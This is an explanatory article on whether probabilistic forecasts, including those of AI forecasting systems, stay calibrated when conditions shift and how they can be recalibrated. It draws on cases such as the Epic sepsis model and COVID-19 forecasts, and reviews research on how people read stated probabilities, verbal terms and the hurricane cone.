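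A developer can also improve consistency without improving accuracy. For example, a system that always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's answers to related questions to make them more consistent. Its forecasts improved on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

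They also published 3,000 checks based on questions that settle by 2028, along with results for GPT-4o. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can test whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years, though GPT-4o will be four years old by then.

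## What happens to calibration when conditions change, and can it be repaired?

A calibration record describes past forecasts, so it is a good guide to future ones only while conditions stay much the same. The mix of cases, the frequency of the event, and the relation between the evidence and the outcome can all change. Each change affects the reliability diagram differently.

### Three kinds of change

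Statisticians call a change in the mix of cases covariate shift. The imaginary forecaster's 70% forecasts came true 83% of the time in politics and 64% in weather, and these errors cancelled out because there were twice as many weather questions as political ones. If a user asks twice as many political questions as weather questions, the point at 70% rises from the diagonal to 77%, although the forecaster is no better or worse in either subject. Multicalibrated forecasts would have stayed on the diagonal.

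Label shift is a change in how often the event happens. Suppose a disease becomes rarer, falling from 20% of patients to 10%, while sick and healthy patients show the same symptoms as before. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds of disease shrink by the same factor, (0.1/0.9)/(0.2/0.8) = 0.44. In the logistic fit, the slope stays at 1 and the intercept falls from 0 to −0.81, the logarithm of 0.44. All the points drop below the diagonal, as in the earlier example with that intercept. Patients whose risk the old model puts at 20% now have a 10% risk.

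The third change, concept shift, is in the relation between evidence and outcome. Suppose an election model relies on polls, and the polls become less accurate. Candidates given an 80% chance now win 65% of the time, and those given 20% win 35% of the time. The curve flattens, with a slope of about 0.45. Other concept shifts can bend the curve in any direction. The model also discriminates less well. If half its forecasts are at 80% and half at 20%, the discrimination term in Murphy's decomposition falls from 0.09 to about 0.02, and no adjustment of the probabilities can restore it.

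In practice, these changes often happen at the same time, and different changes can produce the same diagram. An analyst can spot a new mix of cases immediately by looking at the questions, but usually needs to know the outcomes to identify the other two kinds of change.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the US software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

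In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model, using the records of 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). They measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. Guessing gives 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but Wong and colleagues found 63%. They also found poor calibration, so the scores were a bad guide both to which patients were most at risk and to how large their risk was.

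University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* also reports that the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five. Only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would reduce false alarms. That is true, but the choice of threshold can't explain the gap in AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

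Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores produced after a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that was not clinically meaningful. The relation between evidence and outcome therefore changed between Epic's test and the hospital's, even if the patients did not change.

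Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted the model beforehand. The table shows the threshold score each system needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

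| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version did better at every one. But a score of 30 evidently means different things in different places. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues attribute some of the variation to the mix of patients, because sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis that patients arrive with.

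The figures also leave out some difficult cases. The model is unreliable in the first hour for patients without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The alerts may also have affected the outcomes, because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do both. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which suggests that this effect was small.

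Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local adjustment on 31,951 hospitalizations near Boston. When they took one score per hospitalization, the AUC was 0.86. For patients with sepsis, that score was their highest in the eight hours before onset, which nobody can identify in advance. When they checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital needs hourly results like these to know how many alerts its staff will have to handle.

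### Interval coverage during the pandemic

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from many teams and combined them into a single forecast. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) evaluated 28 models, including the combined one, on forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead. The evaluation covered 79 weeks, up to October 2021.

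On average, the combined forecast did well. Its 95% intervals contained the reported number of deaths 90% of the time, and its 50% intervals 53% of the time. Adjusted for difficulty, its error was 39% lower than that of a baseline that repeated the latest week's number. But many individual models were badly overconfident. Half the models had 95% intervals that covered less than 80% of outcomes, and the worst model's covered only 31%.

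Coverage was less reliable when the epidemic changed direction. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, the combined forecast's 95% intervals covered less than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they covered at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. A good average can hide such failures. If coverage is 70% in one week out of five and 95% in the rest, overall coverage is still 90%.

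Forecasts of new cases were worse than forecasts of deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts. As cases grew in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the 95% intervals contained the reported number. In the last set of combined forecasts that the CDC posted, in December 2021, the reported number was outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon. Deaths are easier to forecast because a rise in cases gives some warning, while routine health data give no comparable warning of a rise in cases.

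Part of this pattern would appear even with perfect calibration. Analysts identify waves only afterwards, and picking the weeks when cases surged also picks forecasts that were too low. But this can't explain coverage below 50%. If growth phases made up a quarter of all weeks and contained all the misses of a calibrated forecaster's 95% intervals, coverage in those phases would still be 80%.

Lopez and colleagues found one set of forecasts, LNQ-ens1, with coverage of at least 90% at the national, state and county levels. Its developers combined three models and adjusted the weights by hand each week based on the previous week's results. This may have helped, but they stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so their record omits two of the hardest periods.

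### Recalibrating probabilities

The simplest repair is to fit a curve to settled forecasts and use it to correct new ones. Logistic recalibration, or Platt scaling, uses the slope and intercept described earlier. If the only change is that the event has become rarer or more common, the analyst can adjust the intercept alone. Isotonic recalibration can fit almost any rising curve, but it needs more data. In the earlier example with five forecasts, the fitted values at the ends were 0 and 1, so using that curve on new questions would produce forecasts of 0% and 100%, each based on a single outcome.

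The AIA Forecaster, an AI system from the investment firm Bridgewater, uses logistic recalibration as its last step. Before that, several agents search for news and make separate forecasts, and a supervising agent resolves their disagreements. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIA Forecaster* that language models tended to stay too close to 50%, so they multiply the log odds by √3, or about 1.73. This turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. They took the number from theoretical work on combining forecasts to avoid fitting the correction to their test questions.

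To compare corrections, they averaged ten forecasts for each question from a ForecastBench dataset. The averaged forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140 before correction, and the table shows their scores afterwards.

| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same dataset | Fitted on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

The fixed correction improved the score by 0.0064, or about 6%. For the middle column, the researchers corrected each forecast with a curve fitted to the other forecasts. For the last column, they fitted the curves to an older set of questions. The logistic curve then kept about half of its improvement, and the isotonic curve only about a seventh. The isotonic curve is more flexible, and it had fitted more patterns in the old questions that did not hold for the new ones.

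Human forecasters show this kind of caution too. The best multiplier for the superforecasters on the same benchmark was 1.72, so a fair comparison should correct both sides' forecasts, which the FiveThirtyNine evaluation did not do. With both corrected, the AIA Forecaster still scored better than the superforecasters.

The same multiplier would make an overconfident system's forecasts worse. Claude Opus 4.5's 20 highest probabilities in the KalshiBench test averaged 95%, but only 70% of those events happened. Multiplying the log odds of a 95% forecast by √3 gives 99.4%, which would worsen the Brier score on such events from about 0.27 to 0.30. A developer therefore needs to know whether a system is overconfident or underconfident before correcting it.

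A single curve also can't correct errors that differ between kinds of question. The computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a hierarchical version on an AI system called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. (He is not the meteorologist behind the decomposition.) In the notation used earlier, the equation is

logit(P) = a + d + b·logit(p),

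where d is a separate correction for each of ForecastBench's nine question sources, such as Polymarket or an economic database. A d of 0.4 would raise a 50% forecast to 60%. The fitting procedure adds a penalty proportional to d², so a source with few settled questions stays close to the shared curve. All sources share the slope b, however, so the method can't fully correct a system that is too cautious on one source and too extreme on another.

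How much recalibration helped depended on the underlying language model. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, ordinary logistic recalibration raised the Brier Index by 0.72 points when the system had market prices and by 1.48 when it did not. The hierarchical version raised it by 0.98 and 1.80. Starting from an index of 70, a gain of 1.8 points would lower the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.080. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model used in the main tests, Kevin Murphy found no statistically clear gain overall. Even that result may overstate the benefit of recalibration, because the data used to fit each correction could include the same question at another date or horizon.

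### Intervals that adjust to their errors

For forecasts of quantities, conformal prediction uses past errors to set the width of the interval. To make a 90% interval, the analyst finds the size that 90% of past errors did not exceed, then extends the interval by that amount on either side of the new forecast. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, but the method assumes that new errors will resemble old ones.

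Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop that assumption by adjusting the interval after every outcome. Let α be the share of misses the user will accept, which is 0.10 for 90% intervals. Let α(t) be the target used for forecast number t, and let err(t) be 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The next target is

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

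where γ sets the speed of adjustment. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the target by 0.009, which makes the next interval wider. A hit raises it by 0.001, which makes the next interval slightly narrower. After nine hits and one miss, the target is back where it started.

Adding up all the changes over T forecasts gives

share of misses − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).

The target can't move far outside 0 to 1. When it is below 0, the interval is infinitely wide and can't miss, so the target rises again. When it is above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so the target falls. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, however conditions change. With γ = 0.01 and a starting target of 0.10, the intervals will miss between about 1% and 11% of 1,000 outcomes.

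*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than ordinary conformal prediction gives, because it applies only to average coverage over the whole series. Suppose a hospital forecasts admissions for 100 weeks. The first 90 weeks are calm and every interval contains the outcome, so the target rises from 0.10 to 0.19 and the intervals become narrower. An epidemic then begins, and the next ten intervals all miss. Each miss lowers the target by 0.009, so after ten weeks it is back at 0.10. Coverage over the 100 weeks is exactly 90%, but all the misses came during the epidemic, when the hospital needed the intervals.

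A larger γ makes the intervals adjust faster, but they can adjust too far. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row take the target from 0.10 to below zero, and the next interval is infinitely wide. The method also can't adjust until outcomes are known. If a forecaster issues four-week forecasts every week, the first miss can't affect the intervals until several more forecasts are out. For forecasts a year ahead, the adjustment may come too late to help.

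### Monitoring and model updates

Monitoring helps only if someone acts on it. The CDC evaluated its case forecasts as results came in. In November 2020, the combined forecast's 95% intervals covered less than half of state-level outcomes, even one week ahead. The agency stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, after further failures. A rule set in advance, such as suspending the forecasts when coverage over four weeks falls below 80%, might have led to an earlier decision. Such a rule would need some tolerance for chance, because a single national surge can cause misses in many states at once.

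A simple check on settled questions is to compare the sum of the forecasts with the number of events that happened. If 200 forecasts average 15%, about 30 events should happen. If the events are independent, the standard deviation is at most about 5, so 45 events would be a clear warning that the forecasts were too low. Errors in particular groups of forecasts take longer to find. Detecting a ten-point error in 80% forecasts takes about 110 of them, or 11 weeks if ten settle each week. Weekly checks also need one of the tests designed for repeated use.

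Some changes should trigger a fresh check before any outcomes arrive. These include a new mix of questions or users, a known break in the conditions behind the old record (such as a new virus variant or a change in election law), and a change in how people measure the outcome. The spread of home testing, for example, may have affected how many covid-19 infections entered the official counts. Users may also act on a warning and prevent the event, which can make a good forecast look wrong.

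A new version of the model is the clearest reason to check again, since the old forecasts came from a different system. Performance can change even when the search tools and instructions stay the same. The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster keeps a running summary of its evidence and current probability. Kevin Murphy found that this summary raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro but brought no gain with GPT-5.4, where the estimated effect was −0.4. Records under a single name can also mix several versions. Cramer and colleagues note that some pandemic forecasting teams changed their models during the evaluation.

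The old record still shows how often such events happen, how hard the questions are and how often people resolve them incorrectly. But its calibration curve, and any correction fitted to that curve, are specific to the old version. If the new version is already calibrated, multiplying its log odds by √3 will turn an 80% forecast into an overconfident 92%.

The safest way to switch is to run both versions on the same questions for a while. When the four health systems did this with the Epic model, the new version triggered the alerts while the old one kept producing scores in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. For a riskier change, the new version can run in the background instead. Comparing versions on the same questions also removes much of the noise. In Kevin Murphy's tests of 12 system configurations, differences between questions accounted for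 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between configurations for less than 3%. If a provider withdraws the old model on the day it releases the new one, users can't compare the two on live questions and have to wait for the new version to build its own record.

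## How do people read a stated probability, and which formats help?

Even a well-calibrated forecast can mislead someone who misunderstands what the number means. Most research on how people read probabilities concerns weather, climate and elections, where the public has seen such numbers for decades.

### What a 30% chance of rain refers to

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 pedestrians in five cities what the forecast in the title means. They offered three readings: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two thirds of the people in New York chose the last reading, which is correct, but only a fifth to a third did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. The most popular answer in the European cities was 30% of the time, which would make rain certain. A few people had other theories,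 such as that three out of ten meteorologists expect rain.

Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people misread forecasts because the forecasts don't say what class of events the percentage refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. Many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients have such a problem, and patients seemed less anxious when they were told this.

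Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) tested separately whether people understood the number in a rain forecast and the event it referred to. In *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, they gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students. Only 39% knew that the official forecast gives the chance of rain at any one point in the area, while 56% thought it meant rain somewhere in the area. On two questions about the number itself, 65% and 90% answered correctly. Replacing the number with words would not have helped, because only 28% correctly identified the event in the forecast "precipitation is likely today". The sample was small, but Frame notes on a University of Reading blog that a 2020 survey also found confusion about the event and not about probability.

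The regional reading is partly right. If every place in a region has a 30% chance of rain, on average 30% of the region will get wet. On a day of scattered showers, the wet area may be close to that average. But a single large storm with a 30% chance of arriving will soak either the whole region or none of it.

It is less clear how much these misreadings affect what people do. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people at what chance of rain they would take an umbrella. Those with the correct reading said 56% on average, and those with the regional reading said 51%, a small difference. But Live Science's *Rainy Weather Forecasts Misunderstood by Many* describes experiments by the psychologist Susan Joslyn in which students who misread a forecast were more likely to say they would take an umbrella or wear a jacket. Errors were less common when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain, which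 is easy to add.

A forecaster of world events can prevent the first kind of error by stating the event, the place and the deadline next to the number. The class of comparable events is harder to supply. A ban on grain exports has no equivalent of "days like tomorrow", so the most natural class is the other events to which the same forecaster has given 30%.

### Words such as "likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines certain words by fixed ranges of probability. "Very likely" means above 90%, and "unlikely" means below 33%. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarizes a test of this system with almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. Each person read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability the writers meant. One group saw only the words in the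 sentences and got the IPCC's table of definitions separately. The other group saw the range inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%. A government that planned flood defences on that reading would treat the forecast as much less certain than the scientists meant.

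Adding numerical ranges to the sentences raised the share of estimates that matched the IPCC's definitions from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Readers also distinguished the terms from one another better, and people who spoke different languages agreed more closely. But about 60% of the estimates still fell outside a range printed in the sentence, which ignorance of the definitions can't fully explain. Some readers may have given their own view of the claim instead of the writers' view, and one of the researchers said that people let their opinions influence how they read the sentences.

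Another option is to change the definitions to suit the readers. Budescu and colleagues asked Americans what the four words meant to them in daily use and chose the cut-offs that produced the most agreement. About 40% of British and Australian readers' estimates matched these cut-offs, compared with 26% under the IPCC's definitions. However, "very likely" then covers a wider range, so it is less informative about an event with a 95% chance. Budescu therefore recommends both bringing the definitions closer to ordinary usage and giving a numerical range every time one of the words appears, which authors may narrow if the evidence allows.

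Two phrases can also express the same probability but leave different impressions. "Unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, while "a small probability" draws attention to the possibility that it will. The IPCC recommends negative phrases like "unlikely" for improbable outcomes. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, argue that this wording undermines the scientists' communication. An AI forecaster that explains its number in words faces the same choice, and a reader may remember the phrase better than the number.

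### A chance of winning mistaken for a share of the vote

Readers can also mistake a probability stated only as a number for a more familiar percentage, such as the share of the vote in election coverage. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have an 87% chance of winning, and a reader used to opinion polls may think the 87% predicts a landslide.

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested this with 4,151 Americans. Each person read about an imaginary Senate race and saw one candidate's forecast vote share, chance of winning, or both. They then estimated both quantities. The table shows the average answers about a candidate with a forecast vote share of 55% and an 87% chance of winning.

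| What people saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the chance of winning expected a lead of 29 points instead of 10. Some had copied the number they saw. Of those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it, compared with 2.1% of those who saw both the chance of winning and the vote share. But people who saw both gave estimates of the chance of winning that were even further from the stated figure.

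Both groups also underestimated the favourite's chance of winning, as the climate readers underestimated "very likely". Some may have understood the 87% but discounted it because they remembered that many election forecasters in 2016 had given more than a 90% chance to Hillary Clinton, who lost.

The two versions of the forecast were not quite equivalent when the vote share came with a margin of error. For 55% of the vote to correspond to an 87% chance of winning, the forecast's standard deviation must be about 4.4 points, which gives a 95% margin of almost 9 points. But half the people shown the vote share also saw a margin of 2 points, which would make victory almost certain. They had better reason to be sure of the result than the people who saw 87%. Yet the people who saw a chance of winning were more certain, by about seven points on a 100-point scale. Adding the margin to the vote share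 made no difference to people's answers, and most seem to have ignored it.

In a second experiment, 1,171 people played five rounds of an election game for money. Voting for one's team cost $1, and each player won $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. The researchers randomly varied the vote share and the chance of winning that players saw before deciding whether to vote. When the chance was 20 points from even, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points, and at 40 points it fell by 6.9. Vote shares had no detectable effect, but they all stayed within 10 points of even and the estimate was imprecise.

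Misunderstanding doesn't explain this drop in voting, since most players could repeat the probabilities correctly and those who scored higher on a numeracy test reacted the same way. Players are also right to save the dollar when one vote is unlikely to matter. Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts might have reduced turnout among Clinton's supporters in 2016, but a game with $2 prizes can't show that. It does show that people can understand a forecast and still behave differently because of its format.

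### The hurricane cone

The US National Hurricane Center's forecast cone is one of the most widely seen pictures of uncertainty. It drew more than 70% of the unique page views on the center's website in the five days before Hurricane Irma approached Miami in 2017, according to Henson (2026), in *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season*.

The cone is an outline around the circles described earlier. Each circle is large enough to have contained two thirds of the agency's errors at its forecast horizon over the previous five years. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* gives radii of 25 nautical miles at 12 hours, 62 at two days and 200 at five days. The published map shows the outline without the circles.

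Every Atlantic storm in a season gets circles of the same size, whether its path is easy or hard to predict. The centre of the storm should be outside any given circle about one time in three, but that rate doesn't apply to the whole path. As the agency explains in its 2008 definition, asking how often a storm's entire path stays inside the cone ignores most timing errors. A storm that moves in the expected direction but too slowly can miss the five-day circle without leaving the cone.

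The cone shows only where the centre of the storm may go, not how large the storm is or where it will do damage. In *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty"*, Evans, Broad and colleagues (2022) showed the cone to 2,847 Florida residents and asked them true-or-false questions.

| Mistaken belief | Share who held it |
|---|---|
| The dotted part of the cone shows the storm at its largest | 58% |
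| Areas outside the cone are not predicted to be damaged | 48% |
| The cone shows every possible path of the storm's centre | 48% |
| The graphic shows the forecast size of the storm | 44% |
| The graphic shows where damage will occur | 40% |

These figures probably overstate how many people hold a definite wrong belief, because people who guess on a true-or-false question are wrong about half the time. Some respondents may also have been careless, because more of them chose the letter for a tropical depression, the weakest kind of storm, as the most worrying than chose the letter for a major hurricane. The respondents were recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and were younger and better educated than the average Floridian. Even so, the graphic has failed at its main job if half its readers have to guess whether they are safe outside the line.

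Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007) had already described these errors in *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida*, which examined newspapers, interviews and 962 public comments after the 2004 hurricane season. They urged forecasters to test such graphics on the public before using them. In 2022, Hurricane Ian turned towards the right-hand edge of its cone and struck near Fort Myers, less than 36 hours after the official track had pointed near Tampa Bay. Its storm surge caused major flooding as far south as Naples, well outside the cone. At least 161 people died, though nobody knows how many of them had relied on the edge of the cone.

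The National Hurricane Center changed the graphic for 2026. It now marks storm warnings inland as well as on the coast, and it shades all five days of the cone the same way, which removes the dotted part that most people in the survey had misread. Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* reports that the inland markings helped people in Florida and Georgia find areas under a watch, which means a storm is possible there, but not areas under a warning, which is more urgent. The markings also did not lead people to think the risk was greater or plan to do more about it.

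The agency also ran an experimental cone alongside the usual one during the 2026 season and collected comments until 30 November. The experimental cone uses ellipses instead of circles, because forecasters make larger errors about a storm's speed than about its direction. The agency expects the centre of a storm to stay inside each ellipse 90% of the time. The ellipses mainly make the cone longer, whereas circles with 90% coverage would make it much wider, and people who were inside it year after year without being hit might stop paying attention.

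The most dangerous misreading of the cone is that places outside it are safe. A 90% cone will make this wrong less often, since fewer storms will cross the line, but floods and wind will still extend beyond it. A wider cone could also strengthen another misreading. Elizabeth Ray, who led the Florida State study, notes that people often take a wider cone to mean a bigger storm.

### Testing formats by the decisions people make

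Researchers can test forecast formats by giving people decisions with real rewards and seeing which format leads to the best results. This is better than asking people what a forecast means, which tests a format only indirectly.

In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), LeClerc, working with Joslyn at the University of Washington, had students play a game in which they managed a company that keeps roads free of ice. On each of 120 nights, they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to spend $1,000 of play money on salt. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. Salting is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. Students who did well earned a few real dollars.

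All four groups saw the temperature, and three also saw other information. The table shows how much each group lost per night compared with the best possible strategy, and how much they trusted the forecasts on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Added to the temperature | Avoidable loss per night | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 |
| Advice on whether to salt | $293 | 2.21 |
| "20% chance" of freezing | $223 | 2.58 |
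| Freezing on "20 out of 100 days like this" | $205 | 2.82 |

Both ways of stating the probability reduced the loss by about a third or more, and the difference between the two was small enough to be due to chance. The advice reduced it much less, although it followed the 17% rule and anyone who always obeyed it would have used the best strategy.

The students who saw percentages still took too many risks. They failed to salt on 65% of the nights when it was worthwhile, compared with 51% for the group that saw only temperatures. Yet they lost less than that group, so they must have taken their risks mostly on nights when not salting added little to their expected losses, such as those with a 20% chance of freezing. The percentages helped them rank the nights, but many seem to have salted only when the chance of freezing was far above the 17% break-even point. Stating that point along with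 the chance might have helped more than either format, but this experiment did not test it.

These results come from students who began with 60 fairly accurate forecasts. Another group began with 60 forecasts whose errors were twice as large, and for them the format made no difference, even after the forecasts improved. A good format may therefore do little for someone whose first forecasts from a forecaster were inaccurate.

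A forecast of a quantity, such as when a bus will arrive, covers a range of possible outcomes. In *When(ish) is My Bus?* (2016), Matthew Kay and colleagues designed the quantile dotplot to show this range. The designer divides the forecast distribution into equally likely parts, for example 20, and draws one dot for each along a time axis. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance. If four dots lie to the left of the eight-minute mark, someone who reaches the stop in eight minutes has a 20% chance of having missed the bus. Readers can count dots instead of judging the area under a curve. In Kay's experiment, people's probability estimates varied slightly less with dots than with a curve, with variance about 1.15 times lower.

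Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, tested whether such displays also improve decisions. They had 408 people each decide 40 times when to leave for a bus. In one scenario, people earned 8 coins for each minute at home watching television and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute at the bus stop. The researchers converted the coins into real pay. After each decision, people saw when the bus had come.

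By the end, people who saw 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible average payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted arrival time (95% interval 2 to 8). Their choices were also more consistent. A curve showing the chance that the bus was still to come worked almost as well, although designers often consider such curves too hard for the public.

Sentences that stated a time and the chance that the bus would arrive then or later gave mixed results. People did nearly as well with them as with dots when that chance was 60% or 99%, but hardly better than with no uncertainty information when it was 85%. The exact order of the sentences may be partly luck, because there is no obvious reason for the middle value to be the worst and only about 40 people saw each of the ten displays. Designers of a sentence also have to choose one probability for every reader,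 while readers with dots can find the one that suits their decision.

A range of outcomes can also be shown by animation. A hypothetical outcome plot shows a series of possible results drawn at random from the forecast, so likely results appear more often. Jessica Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar introduced it in 2015 and found that it helped people judge how often one quantity would exceed another more accurately than error bars did. They did not test decisions. Animation also takes time to watch, and a short look can mislead. If a forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, someone who watches ten frames has a 15% chance of seeing rain in at most one of them.

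All the forecasts in the salting and bus experiments were calibrated, because the researchers drew the outcomes from the stated probabilities. When a forecast is miscalibrated, a format that leads people to use the probability more fully will also lead them to follow its errors more closely. The players could also learn from dozens of similar decisions, each with an immediate result, whereas someone who asks an AI forecaster about a single election can't.

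### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

The salting experiment suggests that stating uncertainty can increase trust, although forecasters sometimes hide it for fear of looking incompetent. Students trusted the forecasts more when they included a probability of freezing, and with nearly 40 students in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A forecast of 35°F looks wrong when the temperature falls to 31°F, unless it also gave a 20% chance of freezing.

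The best-known study of the question is about facts, not forecasts. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. People read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, some with a numerical range and some with a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was verbal. Verbal statements may lower trust more because they leave readers to guess how large the error could be, which a range shows.

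The effect on trust also depends on which kind of uncertainty the forecaster admits. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Lauren Howe and colleagues showed Americans predictions of sea-level rise. Adding a best and a worst case increased trust in the scientists, but the increase disappeared when the text also said that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found a similar pattern in a 2020 review of experiments. Probabilities and error ranges had either improved trust or done it no harm, while reports of disagreement among experts had often reduced it.

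The fear that admitting uncertainty reduces trust is mostly unfounded when the forecaster can express the uncertainty in numbers, but it has more basis for the kinds that are hardest to quantify. Higher trust is not always the right goal, because a forecaster who admits to a poor record ought to lose some trust.

### Uncertainty about the event and about the forecaster

A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A forecaster who knows nothing about two football teams may also give each a 50% chance of winning. For a single bet at even odds, the two forecasts are worth the same. But a report that one team's best players are injured should change the football forecast a great deal, while hardly anything could change the coin forecast. Over a hundred coin tosses, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, but if a forecaster's probabilities are all ten points too high, a hundred decisions based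 on them will share the same error.

A single probability expresses uncertainty about the event, but not about how good the forecaster's information and methods are. The IPCC uses separate terms for the two, such as "likely" for the event and "high confidence" for the strength of the evidence. Readers can easily mix these up because "high confidence" sounds like a high probability, but a scientist can have high confidence that an event has a 10% chance.

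Researchers tested most of the formats in this section, including dots, frequencies and animations, only as ways to show uncertainty about the event. The cone is a partial exception because its width is based on the forecasters' past errors, but readers can't tell that from the picture.

Researchers have mainly tested words as a way to express uncertainty about the forecaster. In experiments using forecasts of overnight temperatures, people saw a quantile dotplot with a statement that the forecaster had low, medium or high confidence in it. They made more cautious decisions when confidence was low and when the dots were more spread out, so they could take account of both kinds of uncertainty at once. But a phrase such as "low confidence" has the same weakness as "likely", because each reader has to decide how much caution it calls for.

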